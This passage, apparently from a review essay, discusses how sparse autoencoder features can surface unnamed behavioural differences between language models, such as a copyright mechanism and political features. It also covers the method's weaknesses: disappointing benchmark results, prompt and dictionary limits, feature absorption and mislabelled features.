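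Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the ideological features, and they name only the copyright mechanism as a meaningful difference they hadn't known about. Most features in the exclusive sets did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The five training runs varied the random seed or the share of exclusive features. The party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. The copyright finding is still one of the better examples of a behavioural difference that nobody had specified, because the intervention confirmed what the feature does.

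### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results in several studies. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the original activations. In a test of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues (2025), four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts more accurately than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a given concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority after such results.

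Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks all start from a concept the researcher can name. The autoencoder is at a disadvantage on such tasks because its imperfect reconstruction can't contain more information about the concept than the original activations do. When the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, the autoencoder can supply a long list of precise candidates, which a logistic regression can't do. The features don't have to be reliable detectors, because once one has suggested an idea, the researcher can label the texts for that idea directly.

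This convincingly explains why the negative results aren't conclusive, but it covers only one type of error. Direct labelling will expose a feature that suggests a false difference, but it can't help find a real difference that no feature represents, or one whose feature is active too rarely for the gap to show.

The division between known and unknown concepts isn't sharp. Jiang and colleagues found that autoencoder features generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings at retrieving texts with a named property, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge other positive results of this kind. One of Peng and colleagues' two main examples of discovery is their own earlier study of what makes people click on headlines. In that study, the autoencoder learned its features without labels, but the researchers used the click data to select among them.

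Language models can also find unspecified differences without a sparse autoencoder. GPT-5, for example, proposed the side effects of knowledge editing from 20 answers per model. Jiang and colleagues' comparisons favour the autoencoder on cost, the size of the differences found and the recovery of planted correlations, but their language-model baselines were simpler than Pope and colleagues' procedure. The case for autoencoders is strongest for patterns that a small sample is likely to miss. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20.

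### What a search can miss

The prompts determine which differences can appear. The unlearned model showed several side effects when prompted with sentence openings but none when prompted with persona statements. Pope and colleagues note that ordinary prompts may also miss rare failures and those that only a hostile user would provoke. The interface that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so it couldn't process a long agent log in one piece.

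The feature dictionary also limits the search. Goodfire's autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, and Jiang and colleagues got their best retrieval results on similar text. They also mention feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate in some cases because a more specific one activates instead. A feature for flattery might then miss flattery about poetry, making flattery look less common than it is.

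Even a suitable feature can be missed if its label is wrong. Jiang and colleagues rewrote the labels of the leading features for this reason, but features with smaller differences kept their original labels. A summarising model then looked for "the most significant, interesting differences", so which of the 200 features contributed to the final ten proposals depended on what that model treated as interesting. Pope and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to prefer differences in content over differences in style. Jiralerspong and Bricken selected features whose descriptions sounded potentially concerning. Each choice is sensible, but each could exclude an important behaviour with a dull description before any statistical test.

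### From a list of differences to a dimension

These tools list differences between models but don't show whether those differences form a latent dimension. In a table with only two models, all the features that differ correlate perfectly with one another, positively or negatively, so twenty unrelated habits would look the same as twenty signs of one trait. The features that Jiang and colleagues found to occur together don't settle this either, because they vary together across texts rather than across models. The features that rise across successive OpenAI models do follow a single dimension, but the researchers supplied it by ordering the models by release.

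To find a dimension, researchers would have to count the discovered features in answers from many models, put the counts in a table with one row per model, and fit a scaling model or factor analysis to it. "Claudiness" and the six A-B-D factors came from similar tables, with benchmark scores or predefined features as the columns. Learned features would allow a wider range of columns, but the analysis would still need far more models than the ten in the Grok-4 study.
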